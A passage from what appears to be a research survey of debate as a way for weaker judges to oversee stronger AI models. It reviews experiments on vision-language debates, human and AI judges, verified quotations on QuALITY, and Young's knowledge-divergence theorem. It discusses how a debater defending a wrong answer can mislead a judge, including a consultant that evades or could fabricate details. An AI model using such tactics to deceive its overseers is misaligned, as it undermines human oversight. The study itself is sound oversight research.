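**The judge misperceives a detail.** It reads the crossing as −0.2 and answers 5. If it overlooked a tick mark, a debater may be able to correct it by saying that the line crosses at −0.5. If it can't resolve the tick mark, it will look again and still see −0.2. The opponent can then insist on −0.2, and the judge's own reading will support the opponent. The number is effectively hidden from this judge, even though it has the image. When the judge and both debaters are copies of one model, the debater defending the right answer may misread the axis too, and will then have to argue against what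 it sees.

**The judge lacks the subject knowledge.** It correctly reads the axis crossing as −0.5 but doesn't know what the crossing represents, so pointing to the axis doesn't help. The debater has to supply the rule that the crossing is −1/Km. The opponent can reply that it is −Km, which would make the answer 0.5, and the picture doesn't show which rule is right. Unless the judge remembers the equation and can work out the rule, it has to decide which debater to believe, as it would on a text question about a fact it never learned.

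**The judge reasons badly.** It reads −0.5 correctly and has the right rule but doesn't invert the number, so it answers 0.5. Pointing to the axis doesn't help here either. But debate should have its best chance in this case, because a debater who writes "1/Km is 0.5, so Km is 2" exposes the mistake in one line that the judge can check.

Debate could correct many reasoning errors without raising the overall MMMU score if false claims about blurry image details misled the judge equally often.

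There is some evidence that models also tend not to correct a misreading by looking again. *Seeing Is Not Checking* (2026) compared how well ten models recovered from errors when the correct evidence was an image and when it was text. It concludes that multimodal reasoning models rely more on what they have written than on what they see. A judge of this kind that has written −0.2 may keep that value however clear the graph is.

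### Debates between vision-language models

Since 2025, several groups have run debates between vision-language models, which take images and text as input. The results depend heavily on whether the judge sees the image.

*Debating for Better Reasoning* (Adhikari and Lapata, 2025) used a judge that couldn't see the images. Four vision models with about 7 billion parameters each answered questions from MMMU and two other benchmarks. When two models disagreed, they debated for two rounds, each defending the answer it had given. The judge, a text-only reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, read the debate and both models' descriptions of the image. On the disputed questions, the weakest debater scored 30.7% alone, and the judge scored 59.3% after that model's debates. For the strongest debater, the rise was only from 55.0% to 60.5%, and consultancy did nearly as well at 59.9%.

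The large gain for the weakest model isn't strong evidence of good judging, since a judge who always sided with its opponent would also have beaten that model by a wide margin. These figures also aren't debate advantages, because they use the debater's accuracy as the baseline instead of the judge's. A text-only model can answer many MMMU questions from general knowledge, so the judge may have known some of the answers before reading the debate. The study shows that a judge who can't see the images can make good use of models that can, but it doesn't test debate when the judge sees everything the debaters see.

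In *Debate with Images*, Fang, Hou and colleagues gave the judge the image. The debaters could mark up the image or zoom in on part of it, and the judge saw the result. One test used HallusionBench questions that can't be answered without looking at the image. The table compares debate with direct answering and with the better of two other methods, step-by-step reasoning and a majority vote among three models.

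| Model | Direct answering | Best method without debate | Debate in words only | Debate with marked or enlarged images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60.1% | 67.2% | 68.4% | 69.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.2% | 73.6% | 73.1% | 75.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 66.5% | 67.2% | 67.2% | 67.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 67.0% | 68.2% | 69.4% | 70.9% |

Debate with images beat direct answering by 1 to 9 points, but it beat the stronger baselines by only 0.5 to 2.7 points. Differences that small could be chance on a test of a few hundred questions, although debate did better in all four comparisons. Adding marked and enlarged images to a debate in words gained 0.5 to 2.2 points. An enlarged crop is a plausible remedy for the blurry tick mark, because many vision models shrink large images before processing them and lose fine detail. In that case the debater is again giving the judge evidence that the judge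 didn't effectively have.

Debate helped more with spotting deception, the task Fang and colleagues designed it for. The judge had to decide whether a model's answer misrepresented what the model's own reasoning showed it had seen in the picture. GPT-4o agreed with human annotators in 61.5% of cases on its own and in 76.0% after a debate. Qwen2.5-VL rose from 65.6% to 77.3%, while Gemini and Claude gained 3 to 4 points. GPT-4o gained 12 of its 14.5 points from debate in words alone, so better views of the image can't be the main reason it improved. On its own, it had missed about half of the deceptive answers, and a debater assigned to argue that an answer was deceptive could point out what it had overlooked. But some of the improvement may just come from the judge becoming more suspicious. When Fang and colleagues added debaters to the accusing side, the judge caught more deception but also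 made more false accusations.

Other designs are less informative about the debate advantage. The judge in *iMAD* (2025) also receives the image and is told to check the debaters' claims against it. *WISE* (Cherian, Doyle and colleagues, 2025) replaces the judge with a statistical method for combining answers from several models. It improved accuracy by 2% to 7% over other ways of running debates and combining answers, but this gain was not measured against a single model answering directly.

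*M3MAD-Bench* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest comparison of debate with direct answering, testing five vision models on six image benchmarks, with 500 questions from each. The main text doesn't specify whether the model giving the final answer sees the image, but the same model plays every part. In the adversarial format, one copy argues for an answer and another must oppose it. The table shows the average over all six benchmarks and separate results for MME, which asks yes-or-no questions mostly about what is in a picture, and VisualPuzzles, which tests reasoning.

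| Model | Average: direct | Average: debate | MME: direct | MME: debate | VisualPuzzles: direct | VisualPuzzles: debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 45.2% | 39.0% | 73.4% | 57.8% | 34.4% | 33.8% |
| LLaVA-Next-7B | 19.0% | 21.4% | 40.2% | 50.8% | 18.0% | 18.0% |
| InternVL3-8B | 49.7% | 39.1% | 85.0% | 50.2% | 38.2% | 37.4% |
| InternVL3-14B | 49.4% | 49.8% | 76.8% | 66.4% | 40.2% | 46.2% |
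| GPT-4o-mini | 44.3% | 37.9% | 72.6% | 61.8% | 38.8% | 37.8% |

Adversarial debate lowered the average score of three of the five models. On MME, four of the five lost between 10 and 35 points, while on VisualPuzzles scores changed little, except that InternVL3-14B gained 6 points. This difference is consistent with false claims about a picture being harder to refute than faulty steps in an argument. But the models also started well above chance on MME, so their scores had more room to drop, and the difference is only suggestive.

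A cooperative format, in which three copies of a model each used a different method to work through the image and then compared answers, did better. It raised each of the five models' averages, by between 0.1 and 6 points. Li and colleagues also examined 100 failed debates, on text as well as images. In 65, the copies had reinforced one another's mistakes. In another 17, one copy had reached the right answer but the final step failed to select it.

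## Human and AI judges reading the same debates

Apart from Rahman and colleagues' study of COVID-19 claims, the experiments so far on questions like these used AI judges. Carro and colleagues showed people and AI models debates from the same set and hid no sources from either group. People became more accurate after reading the debates, but most of the models did not.

### The statements and the debates

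Carro and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of statements, ten on each of ten scientific and technological topics that they expected few people to know well. The topics include mirror-image molecules, exascale computers and pictures of black holes. Each pair has one true statement and one false statement of similar length and detail.

Each topic also has a true and a false general statement, and the false statement in each pair fits the false general one. For supersonic aircraft, the false general statement is that nobody has built an aircraft that reliably flies faster than sound. In the pair about US policy in the 1970s, the true statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights, and the false one is that it paid for exploratory research and then lost interest because the idea wasn't viable.

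Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair for three rounds, with at most 100 words per turn. Each had to argue from the general statement on its side. The researchers feared that without this rule, two models trained to be truthful would end up saying the same thing in different words. In the aircraft debate, one debater pointed out that Concorde began carrying passengers in 1976, while the other had to maintain that no such aircraft really worked and that a government can't ban something that doesn't exist.

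Every judge chose a statement, rated their confidence from 0 to 100, read the debate and chose again. The first choice was the direct-answering baseline. The human judges came from Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay, and were told not to look anything up.

The study includes 507 human decisions, but its main result is based on only 92 of them, from people who read one debate by themselves and then answered the same question again. Another 80 people questioned a single Claude consultant instead. The rest either answered a different question on the same topic after the debate, or then discussed the debate with other people or with AI models.

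### What people gained

Among the 92, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = .028, corrected for multiple tests). Nineteen people switched from the wrong statement to the right one, and four did the reverse. Accuracy did not improve with consultancy (51.3% to 48.8%), although those judges' average confidence rose from 57 to 73.

The difference between debate and consultancy is less certain than it looks. The two groups started ten points apart, partly because more of the debate group believed the false general statement. They finished nine points apart, a difference that chance could easily produce in groups of this size. With only 92 people answering, a score of 57.6% is also not clearly better than a coin toss.

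People in the two discussion experiments also read a debate and answered again before any discussion began, so including them gives a better estimate. Accuracy rose by 11 points among the 127 people in one experiment and by 4 points among the 105 in the other, though neither gain was significant alone. Together with the original 92, they make 324 judges, whose accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%, with 58 changing a wrong answer to a right one and 25 doing the reverse. This gain of about ten points is very unlikely to be luck and is probably closer to the truth than the headline figure of sixteen.

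Simply answering a second time probably doesn't explain the gain, since the consultancy group also answered twice and didn't improve.

Discussion after the debate added nothing. In the human-only groups, accuracy was 63.0% before discussion and 62.2% after it. Voting worked better. Carro and colleagues sorted people who had read the same debate into groups of three and took the majority answer, which was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. This is about what one would expect from three independent judges who are each right with probability p = 0.586:

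p³ + 3p²(1 − p) ≈ 0.63

Voting therefore helped by averaging out individual errors, which works only if the debate has first brought the typical judge above 50%.

### AI judges without a planted belief

Eight AI models judged the debates with no instructions about what to believe beforehand.

| Judge | Before debate | After debate | Change in points | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | +5.6 | .044 |
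| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | +3.0 | .16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | −0.5 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | −1.5 | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | −6.3 | .068 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.2% | 58.6% | −9.6 | .48 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.4% | 62.8% | −11.6 | .17 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | −24.8 | < .01 |

Only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss were significant. Accuracy barely changed for the other proprietary models, except Claude Sonnet 4, which did worse after debate and even worse after consultancy. All three small open models lost accuracy, and the drops for Qwen and Llama were large enough that a bigger sample might have confirmed them.

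Much of the small models' loss of accuracy comes from the order of the arguments. Gemma was right 67.7% of the time when the argument for the true statement came first and 27.3% of the time when it came second, so it must have chosen the first side in about 70% of debates. Llama showed a similar pattern, scoring 83.3% and 42.4%. Before the debate, these models' answers came from their training, but afterwards they depended heavily on argument order.

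Some of the AI judges' losses may also come from the prompt rather than the debate. The final-decision prompt that Carro and colleagues print restates the judge's first answer, then instructs it to rely only on that belief and the debate, not on general knowledge. They print no other version for judges without a planted belief. A model that followed this instruction would have had to ignore much of the knowledge behind its first answer, while people were free to use whatever they remembered about Concorde.

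### AI judges with a planted belief

Most models already knew most of the answers, so debate had few mistakes to correct. To lower the models' starting accuracy to the human level, Carro and colleagues added one of the two general statements to each model's instructions, the true one half the time and the false one otherwise.

| Judge | True belief: before → after | False belief: before → after | Average: before → after |
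|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 91.4% → 93.4% | 13.1% → 8.1% | 52.3% → 50.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.4% → 99.5% | 16.7% → 5.6% | 51.5% → 52.5% |
| GPT-4o | 89.9% → 95.0% | 17.7% → 26.8% | 53.8% → 60.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99.0% → 100% | 6.1% → 7.6% | 52.5% → 53.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.0% → 100% | 3.5% → 20.2% | 50.3% → 60.1% |

The averages can be misleading. GPT-5.2's rose by only one point because the model gained 13 points when it had the true belief and lost 11 when it had the false one. Claude Sonnet 4 showed a weaker version of the same split. Only GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro clearly improved with both beliefs, and their overall gains of 7 and 10 points were significant.

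The debates' rules may explain why GPT-5.2 moved in both directions. Each debater argued openly from its general statement, so the transcript made it obvious which answer went with which belief. A model playing someone who thinks supersonic flight is impossible could then pick the matching answer more reliably, without being persuaded of anything.

The prompts encouraged this by instructing the model to respond authentically from its assigned perspective but also to change its mind if the debate gave strong enough reasons. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that these instructions may conflict, and that some results may reflect how a model resolves the conflict rather than a real change of belief.

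Consultancy had the opposite effect on Claude Sonnet 4. Its accuracy fell from 92% to 75% with the true belief and rose from 11% to 21% with the false one, so the consultant partly persuaded it in both cases. The average again hardly changed.

With the small open models, the researchers also tried adding a demographic profile to the prompt and adjusting the network's internal activity to resemble that of a character, such as an astronomer or someone afraid of flying. Debate didn't significantly improve any of these models under any combination of methods. Qwen, when its prompt told it to hold the false belief, fell from 44.7% to 13.5%.

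An average near 50% therefore means something different for these models than for people. The models were nearly always right with one belief and nearly always wrong with the other, and they reported high confidence either way. The people were mostly unsure, with an average confidence of 58 before the main debates.

### Why people gained more than most models

Carro and colleagues think the main reason is what the judges already knew. They say debate helps most when it gives the judge new information. Few of the human judges knew much about fusion records or exascale computers, but the facts were probably in the models' training data.

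Limited room for improvement fits the stronger models' results well. Gemini 3 Flash began at 93%, so it couldn't have gained ten points. GPT-5.2 and both Gemini models corrected at least as large a share of their initial mistakes as people did, but they had far fewer to correct. The explanation fits the small models badly. Gemma, Llama and Qwen could have gained between 26 and 32 points, but their scores fell.

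The human judges also began with many more false beliefs than the models without planted ones, because about half of them held the false general belief. Carro and colleagues wanted this split, so they dropped some responses at random from whichever group was larger. They report that the split was already fairly even, so this probably changed the sample only a little.

Among the 324 people, accuracy rose from 28% to 44% for those who held the false general belief and from 65% to 70% for those who held the true one. The first group accounted for 23 of the 33 net corrections, and the second group's gain could be due to chance. If nearly everyone had started with the true general belief, as the stronger models seem to have done, the human gain would probably have been smaller.

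A judge who starts at 28% can also improve just by becoming less sure of a false belief, without recognising which argument is better. This can't be the whole explanation, because a debate that only made judges less sure would have moved the other group down towards 50%.

There is only weak evidence for another possible explanation, that models have trouble changing an answer once they have given it. Without a planted belief, Claude Sonnet 4 did revise its answers, but it abandoned 17 right ones and corrected only 5 wrong ones. A model with a planted false belief that keeps its answer may simply be following its instructions.

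The first answers show how much each judge already knew, but the study had no group of people who knew most of the answers and no model that didn't know them. It therefore can't show whether people gained more because they judge debates better or because they knew less. Statements about events after the models' training ended would be a better test, since neither people nor models would know the answers.

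The size of the capability gap is also uncertain. Carro and colleagues chose their judges by general benchmark scores and didn't report how often Claude Opus 4.5 could identify the true statements. They say the gap was narrow for the proprietary models, which may be one reason debate helped them so little.

They also wrote the statements themselves and had no domain experts check them. One general statement they count as true is that 3D printing has made it possible to fabricate human organs. Specialists might well dispute this, because printing living tissue is a long way from printing a working organ for transplant. Such errors would count most against the most knowledgeable judges, which were usually the models.

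### Contested claims with hidden sources

In Rahman and colleagues' study of COVID-19 claims, people also improved after debate, by 6.9 points, but the debaters had evidence that the judges couldn't see. The researchers gave the debaters, two copies of GPT-4o, search results for each claim, including some from unreliable websites that supported the false side. Judges saw the claim and the arguments and could question either debater, but they couldn't open the sources. The study compared debate with consultancy and with each judge's first answer.

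People who accepted the scientific consensus on COVID-19 and people who were sceptical of it both gained seven points from debate. Rahman and colleagues emphasise that debate's lead over consultancy was much bigger for those who accepted the consensus, at 15.2 points against 4.7 for the sceptics. The leads differ because consultancy made those who accepted the consensus worse and the sceptics better.

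The debate judges were also more careful and more practised than the consultancy judges, which complicates the comparison. All 68 judges did the consultancy sessions first, and the researchers then picked 51 of them for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. This doesn't cast doubt on the debate judges' improvement over their own first answers, but less careful judges might have improved less.

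AI judges did about as well as people here. After the debates, GPT-4o was right 69.8% of the time, Qwen2.5-7B 70.7%, and people 70.1%. Giving GPT-4o the profile of one of the human judges, including that person's views on COVID-19, raised its accuracy to as much as 78.5%. In Carro and colleagues' study, by contrast, the five proprietary models with planted beliefs finished between 51% and 61%. A model given someone's opinions on vaccines and masks is probably freer to use its own knowledge than one told to believe something that points directly to the wrong answer.

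In the published version of the study, human judges also assess claims about climate change. Rahman and colleagues report that debate outperformed consultancy by 4% to 10% across the two subjects.

### People with an assistant and no opponent

If people gain from debate mainly because models know things they don't, they should also be able to learn from a model without a debate. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, tested this on MMLU, the exam questions on which AI judges had gained little from debate. People saw the question and all four options, and could ask a chat assistant anything but could not search the web. The assistant had no source of its own and no instructions to defend a particular answer.

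Without the assistant, the same people scored 57.2% on a different set of 100 questions. With it, they scored 75.4%. The assistant alone scored 65.6% at best, so the participants weren't just copying its answers. They learned to trust it on facts and distrust its arithmetic. Many asked for definitions before mentioning the question, or tested each option separately as true or false, restarting the conversation each time so that earlier replies wouldn't influence the next one.

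This small trial had five participants, and Bowman and colleagues left out one who scored 84% unaided, because that person didn't need the assistant's knowledge. Participants also saw the correct answer after every question, so they could learn which tactics worked. Their accuracy barely improved, though, between the first and second halves of the assisted questions. They answered the assisted questions first, so practice should have favoured the baseline.

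Still, a gain of 18 points is large for people who could see the whole question, and it came without any debate. An opponent might have helped with the remaining mistakes. When Bowman and colleagues combined the participants' answers, weighting each by confidence, the answers with the highest possible combined confidence were wrong 19% of the time. Participants sometimes accepted a false claim because it sounded plausible and they didn't know enough to check it.

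## Whether a debate can tell the judge anything new when nothing is hidden

Debate produces its largest gains in experiments where the debaters have read something the judge hasn't. Khan and colleagues ran the best-known one on QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions about long texts. They chose science-fiction stories of about 7,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Most date from the 1950s to the 1970s, and the judges were unlikely to have read them. They kept only questions that every annotator with unlimited time had answered correctly, but that fewer than half had answered correctly after 45 seconds with the story. The answers were therefore clear but took careful reading to find.

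Both debaters were copies of GPT-4-Turbo and had the full story. The judge, a person or an AI model, had only the question, the two answers and the debate.

| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate | With the full story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI model | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% | about 89% |

The last figure for people comes from an earlier study of QuALITY's harder questions, and Khan and colleagues expect people would do better on their filtered set. Debate gave both kinds of judge a 28-point advantage, much larger than any in the experiments with shared inputs. This comparison drew its questions from a set of only 47, but AI judges also did significantly better with debate on a larger set of 400.

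Khan and colleagues gave the debaters a way to prove what the story contained. A debater put quotation tags around a passage, and a program searched the story for an exact match, ignoring punctuation and capitalization. The transcript marked the passage as verified or unverified, and Khan and colleagues told the judge to trust only verified quotations. Without this tool, a debater defending the wrong answer could have invented a different plot in which its answer was right, and the judge would have had no way to find out.

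### Quotations and arguments

A QuALITY transcript contains both quotations and arguments about them. To see which part helped, Khan and colleagues ran debates with quotations only, with arguments only and with both, using GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. The judge was most accurate with quotations only, considerably less accurate with both, and least accurate with arguments only. Adding arguments apparently hurt because free prose made it easier for the debater with the wrong answer to mislead the judge. They kept the arguments in their main experiments because people find such debates more natural to read.

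Kenton and colleagues take this as a sign that the judge's accuracy on QuALITY comes mostly from verified quotes rather than from argument. They also doubt that people supervising a far more capable system would have such a convenient tool.

The human judges seem to have depended on quotes too. Of the 16 who answered a questionnaire, 13 said they mostly relied on quotes to decide. In 67% of the debates they judged wrongly, the cause was that the debater with the right answer had quoted the wrong lines. Often the story contained a sentence that would have settled the question, but the debater never used it. The judge made an invalid leap of logic in only 2% of the wrong decisions.

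AI judges did better when they read the text themselves than when they read a debate about it. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, the AI judge scored about 17 points higher with the story than with the debate. Kenton and colleagues tested four judges on three tasks where the text was normally hidden from the judge. All four did best when they read the article themselves, including Gemma 7B, the weakest. A judge who sees everything the debaters see already has this advantage.

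An opponent can still help bring out evidence. The consultants had the same story, quotation tool and total word limit as the debaters, but the AI judge scored only 54% after consultancy. In 74% of the consultancies that people judged wrongly, they had failed to get the key evidence out of a consultant defending the wrong answer. In a debate, the opponent has a strong incentive to quote whatever the other side leaves out.

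An opponent can help the judge without rebutting anything. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) tested a format called double consultancy on QuALITY. Two models argue for different answers without seeing each other's case, and the judge reads both cases together. Any advantage debate has over this format should come from the debaters' replies to each other. Double consultancy closed most of the gap between ordinary consultancy and debate, so most of debate's lead came from showing the judge evidence for both answers. Similarly, Khan and colleagues found that human judges did no better when they could question the debaters between rounds.

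The arguments may still have helped. When Arnesen and colleagues trained debaters to win, judges became 4 points more accurate, but training consultants to persuade brought no such improvement. Better debaters may also choose better quotations, however. In Khan and colleagues' tournament, stronger debaters used longer quotations, and more of their quotations passed verification.

Debate doesn't always help even when some evidence is hidden from the judge. Kenton and colleagues note that the first QuALITY experiments, in which human debaters had one or two turns each, didn't significantly improve judges' accuracy. In a later study, debate helped when the debaters were skilled humans but not when GPT-4 took their place. The debaters have to find the right passage and show it to the judge, much as the honest debater in the handwritten-digit experiment had to pick the right pixel.

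### GPQA with and without the expert's explanation

The gap between QuALITY and exam questions could have many causes, because the questions have little in common. Kenton and colleagues made a closer comparison possible by using two versions of GPQA, in which each question comes with an expert's detailed explanation of why the answer is right. In one version, the debaters could read this explanation and quote from it, and a program verified the quotations. In the other, neither the debaters nor the judge saw it.

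The version of GPQA with the explanation is one of the hidden-text tasks, where debate helped most judges, and the version without it is one of the closed questions, where debate did little. We would expect this if debate helped because evidence was hidden. But the significance tests covered whole groups of tasks, so they don't show that the contrast holds for GPQA alone.

The explanation also changes what the debaters know and how the evidence is balanced. In Khan and colleagues' early trials, GPT-4 debaters lacked the knowledge to argue well about GPQA, which the explanation now supplies. But an expert writes the explanation to support the right answer, whereas a long story usually offers something to both sides. The debater defending the wrong answer therefore has little to quote, and a single verified sentence from the other side may settle the question.

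A third version could separate these effects. The debaters would read the explanation but couldn't quote it as verified text, so they would know the answer but have to convince the judge by argument. If the gain disappeared, the verified text must have caused it. If the gain remained, knowledgeable debaters can help a judge even without verified text to quote.

### The argument that the transcript adds nothing

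The hidden-text results suggest a simple explanation for the poor results with shared inputs. Debate works by delivering evidence, so when the judge already has the evidence, there is nothing left to deliver. This argument depends on three premises:

1. The judge has every input that the debaters have.
2. The debaters know nothing relevant that the judge doesn't know.
3. The judge has drawn every consequence of its inputs and its knowledge.

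If all three are true, reading the transcript can't improve the judge's answer. Let X be the inputs, B the judge's background knowledge, T the transcript and Y the right answer. The debaters produce T from X, from knowledge that is already in B, and from the random element in how a model chooses its words. That random element has nothing to do with which answer is right, so

P(Y | X, B, T) = P(Y | X, B)

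The probability of each answer is the same with the transcript as without it, so a judge who has already worked out these probabilities gains nothing by reading the transcript.

Sharing the inputs guarantees only the first premise. The second depends on what each model learned in training, and the third on how well the judge reasons. If a debater answers more accurately than the judge from the same inputs, the second or third premise must be false, because the debater either knows something relevant that the judge doesn't or has worked out something that the judge hasn't. Both are usually true of a much stronger debater.

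The argument therefore can't explain why debate adds so little when there is a large capability gap. It fits better when one model plays every part, as in Khan and colleagues' first trial with GPT-4. Even then, the third premise is only roughly true. A model often does better if it reasons step by step, which means it hadn't drawn every consequence on its first attempt.

Khan and colleagues offer a weaker explanation that doesn't need all three premises. A judge who knows as much as the debaters can ignore the transcript, much as Kenton and colleagues suggested for closed questions. This could also happen with stronger debaters, where the judge would rely on its first impression even though the transcript might contain something new.

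### A factor and a date

Two debaters might argue about whether 8,633 is prime. A judge working alone would have to look for a number that divides it. It's enough to try the primes up to its square root, about 92.9. There are 24 of them, and only the last, 89, divides 8,633. A weak judge could easily make a mistake or give up before reaching it.

A stronger debater can simply write that 8,633 = 89 × 97. The judge can check this in one line:

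89 × 97 = 89 × 100 − 89 × 3 = 8,900 − 267 = 8,633

A debater can tell the judge something new by giving the two factors of a number in the question. The factors follow from the question and nobody hid them, but the judge hadn't worked them out for itself. If the opponent claims that the multiplication is wrong, the judge can redo it.

Debate can also help when the honest side has no such short proof. The number 8,641 is prime, and showing this directly takes 24 divisions. An opponent who says it isn't prime is claiming it has a factor, so the honest debater can ask for it. The judge can check each suggestion with one division. If the opponent can't name a factor that works, this is good evidence that none exists, provided the opponent is capable enough to have found one if there were one. Irving and colleagues' theory also relies on a capable opponent.

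A debate about a date is different because the judge can't check either debater's claim. Suppose the question is whether two countries signed a minor treaty in 1839 or 1842. One debater learned the right year in training, but the judge never did and can't work it out from the question. The debaters give different years, and each adds that historians agree. The judge is no better off than before, because the right year was already in the answer options.

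The debater who knows the year could try to connect it to something the judge knows. It might say that a king who died in 1840 signed the treaty. If the judge knows when the king died, the judge can easily check that date, but still has to take the debater's word that the king signed, and the opponent can say that his successor did. In QuALITY, a program could end the dispute by confirming the quotation, but here the debater has only replaced one unsupported claim with another.

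Asking for details sometimes exposes a false claim. In a consultancy transcript from Kenton and colleagues, a Gemini 1.5 Pro consultant argues that an AI program first beat a professional Go player in 1996. The judge asks for the names of the program and the player. The consultant eventually names a program, Handtalk, but never the player, and the judge rejects its answer. But the judge was also Gemini 1.5 Pro and may have already known the right answer. A consultant more willing to fabricate would have invented a player, so evasiveness is useful evidence only when the model defending the wrong answer is bad at lying.

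A debater's extra knowledge helps the judge when the judge can check it. The judge can check a factorisation or a verified quotation, but usually not a remembered date, even though the date may be just as new to it. Most exam questions involve both kinds of knowledge. A chemistry question, for example, may depend partly on a calculation that the judge can follow and partly on a property of a compound that it has to take on trust.

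Khan and colleagues expect that useful forms of debate will need evidence the judge can verify, such as quotations from trusted sources, experimental data for physics or simulators for mathematics. Letting the debaters look up the treaty in a reference work would help. But if the judge can use the same reference work, the fair baseline is a judge who looks up the date without a debate.

This also makes QuALITY a favorable test for debate, because nearly all of the debaters' extra knowledge is text that a program can verify. Kenton and colleagues argue that debaters should ideally have several kinds of advantage over the judge, including reasoning, creativity and factual knowledge, because future systems will probably surpass people in all of these. Carro and colleagues make the same argument when explaining their study's design. Even an argument that the judge could check doesn't help if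 the judge fails to use it, which often happens.

### Young's theorem

*Knowledge Divergence and the Value of Debate for Scalable Oversight* (Young, 2026) gives a mathematical version of the idea that debate depends on differences in knowledge. In the model, each possible output is a point in a space with many dimensions, and each debater can reach only the outputs in its own subspace, a flat region of that space. An arrow of length 1 represents what the judge is looking for, and outputs score higher the further they lie in its direction.

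The best score a debater can reach alone is the length of the arrow's projection onto that debater's subspace. This score is 1 if the arrow lies within the subspace and 0 if it is at right angles to it. We call the better debater's score K.

A debate, in this model, gives access to everything that either debater could contribute, including combinations of the two. The second debater's contribution is the part of the arrow that lies in the combined space but that the better debater can't reach. Call its length η. This part is at right angles to the better debater's shadow, so by Pythagoras' theorem the combined score is √(K² + η²), and the gain from debate is:

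advantage = √(K² + η²) − K

Young also calls this the debate advantage, but measures it relative to the better debater's score rather than the judge's unaided accuracy. The scores in the model are lengths, not percentages of questions answered correctly.

If K = 0.8 and η = 0.1, the advantage is √0.65 − 0.8, or about 0.006. If η = 0.6, it is √1 − 0.8, or 0.2. This is the most a debater with K = 0.8 can gain, because the arrow has length 1 and so K² + η² can't exceed 1. Making η six times larger makes the advantage about 32 times larger. When η is much smaller than K, the advantage is roughly η²/(2K), so a small difference in knowledge gives almost no advantage. When η is much larger than K, the advantage is close to η.

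Young gives an example in which two debaters share some knowledge and each knows something the other doesn't. One might know medicine and the other law, and the question might depend equally on both. Each alone scores 1/√2, or about 0.71. Together they score 1, so the advantage is about 0.29.

If both debaters have the same subspace, η is zero and so is the advantage of debate. Young applies this to models with the same training data and concludes that debate between them gains nothing over a single model that criticises its own output. Two copies of one model therefore gain nothing by debating in Young's model, although Irving and colleagues had thought it convenient that such copies would be evenly matched. Young's assumption that the same training data produces the same subspace is an idealisation. Young accepts that models of different sizes, or even two training runs of one model, may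 retain different things from the same data.

A second result is that competition, which gives debaters a reason to expose each other's errors, can also stop them from combining what they know into a better answer. Suppose debaters score R if they combine their knowledge and P if both hold back, and each gets an extra reward for arguing only for its own side. They will combine their knowledge only if this reward is smaller than R − P. If it is larger, the first debater does better by holding back, and the second then holds back too.

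The main theorem is of little use for working out how much a weak judge can learn from stronger debaters, because its formula compares the debaters with each other and leaves out the judge's own knowledge. If two copies of a strong model debate whether 8,633 is prime, η and Young's advantage are both zero, since the two copies together know no more than one. But a judge who would otherwise have guessed can still come away certain of the answer.

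The formula also assumes that the judge scores everything correctly. If only one debater knows the year of the treaty, η can be positive and the formula then gives a gain, but a real judge who can't tell which year is right gains nothing. Young acknowledges this limitation, along with the assumptions that the score is linear and that both debaters play as well as possible. The result is therefore an upper limit on what pooling the debaters' knowledge could achieve.

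K is also the best score a model's knowledge allows, and a model may not reach it on a first attempt. The theorem therefore assumes that the debaters, like the judge in the third premise, have already drawn every consequence of what they know. When real models haven't, a debate between two copies could still help them by giving them more time to think. The practical question is whether arguing is a better use of that time than answering again.

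### Debate among equals and repeated sampling

Several experiments from 2026 compare debate with repeated sampling as ways to use extra computation. Their debates usually have no separate judge and no assigned sides. Each model answers the question, reads the others' answers and reasoning, and may revise its own. After a few rounds, the majority answer wins. In repeated sampling, one model answers the same question several times independently, and the majority answer wins.

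*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) compared debate with voting across 23 small and medium-sized open models. Three copies of a model debated for three rounds, producing nine answers. The vote was over nine independent answers from the same model. The table gives average accuracy on 100 questions per task. CommonsenseQA consists of everyday questions with five answer options.

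| Task | Single answer | Debate | Vote over nine answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2% | 91.5% | 90.6% |
| Grade-school maths (GSM8K) | 87.9% | 91.2% | 91.0% |
| MMLU | 69.9% | 76.5% | 76.8% |
| CommonsenseQA | 72.6% | 78.3% | 80.6% |

Debate and voting each improved on a single answer by 6.6 points on MMLU, even though voting involves no discussion. The only significant difference between the two methods was on CommonsenseQA, where voting was ahead by 2.3 points. Debate also used 3.4 times as many tokens, mostly because each model read the others' answers in every round. With the same number of tokens, the vote could have included many more answers.

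During the discussions, models changed a wrong answer to a right one in 7.6% of cases and a right answer to a wrong one in 4.0%. Nearly all the benefit came from the first exchange. But nine independent attempts corrected at least as many mistakes, because a model that gets a question wrong once often gets it right on most of its other attempts.

A technical fault initially made debate look worse than it was. Some models wrote so much that the transcript exceeded the length they could process, and they returned empty answers, which counted as wrong. In one set of comparisons, debate trailed voting by 1.84 points before Ferreira and colleagues fixed the fault and by 0.06 points afterwards. Other studies of long debates could have the same undetected problem.

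*The Cost of Consensus* (2026) used a different control, in which each model revised its own answer over several rounds without seeing the other models' answers. On a set of hard MMLU questions, revising alone did as well as debate or better for all three models tested. On difficult arithmetic problems, Llama-3.1-8B scored 41.0% by revising alone and 39.3% with debate, not a significant difference. Both methods did much better than answering once, so the models benefited from another try whether or not they saw other models' arguments.

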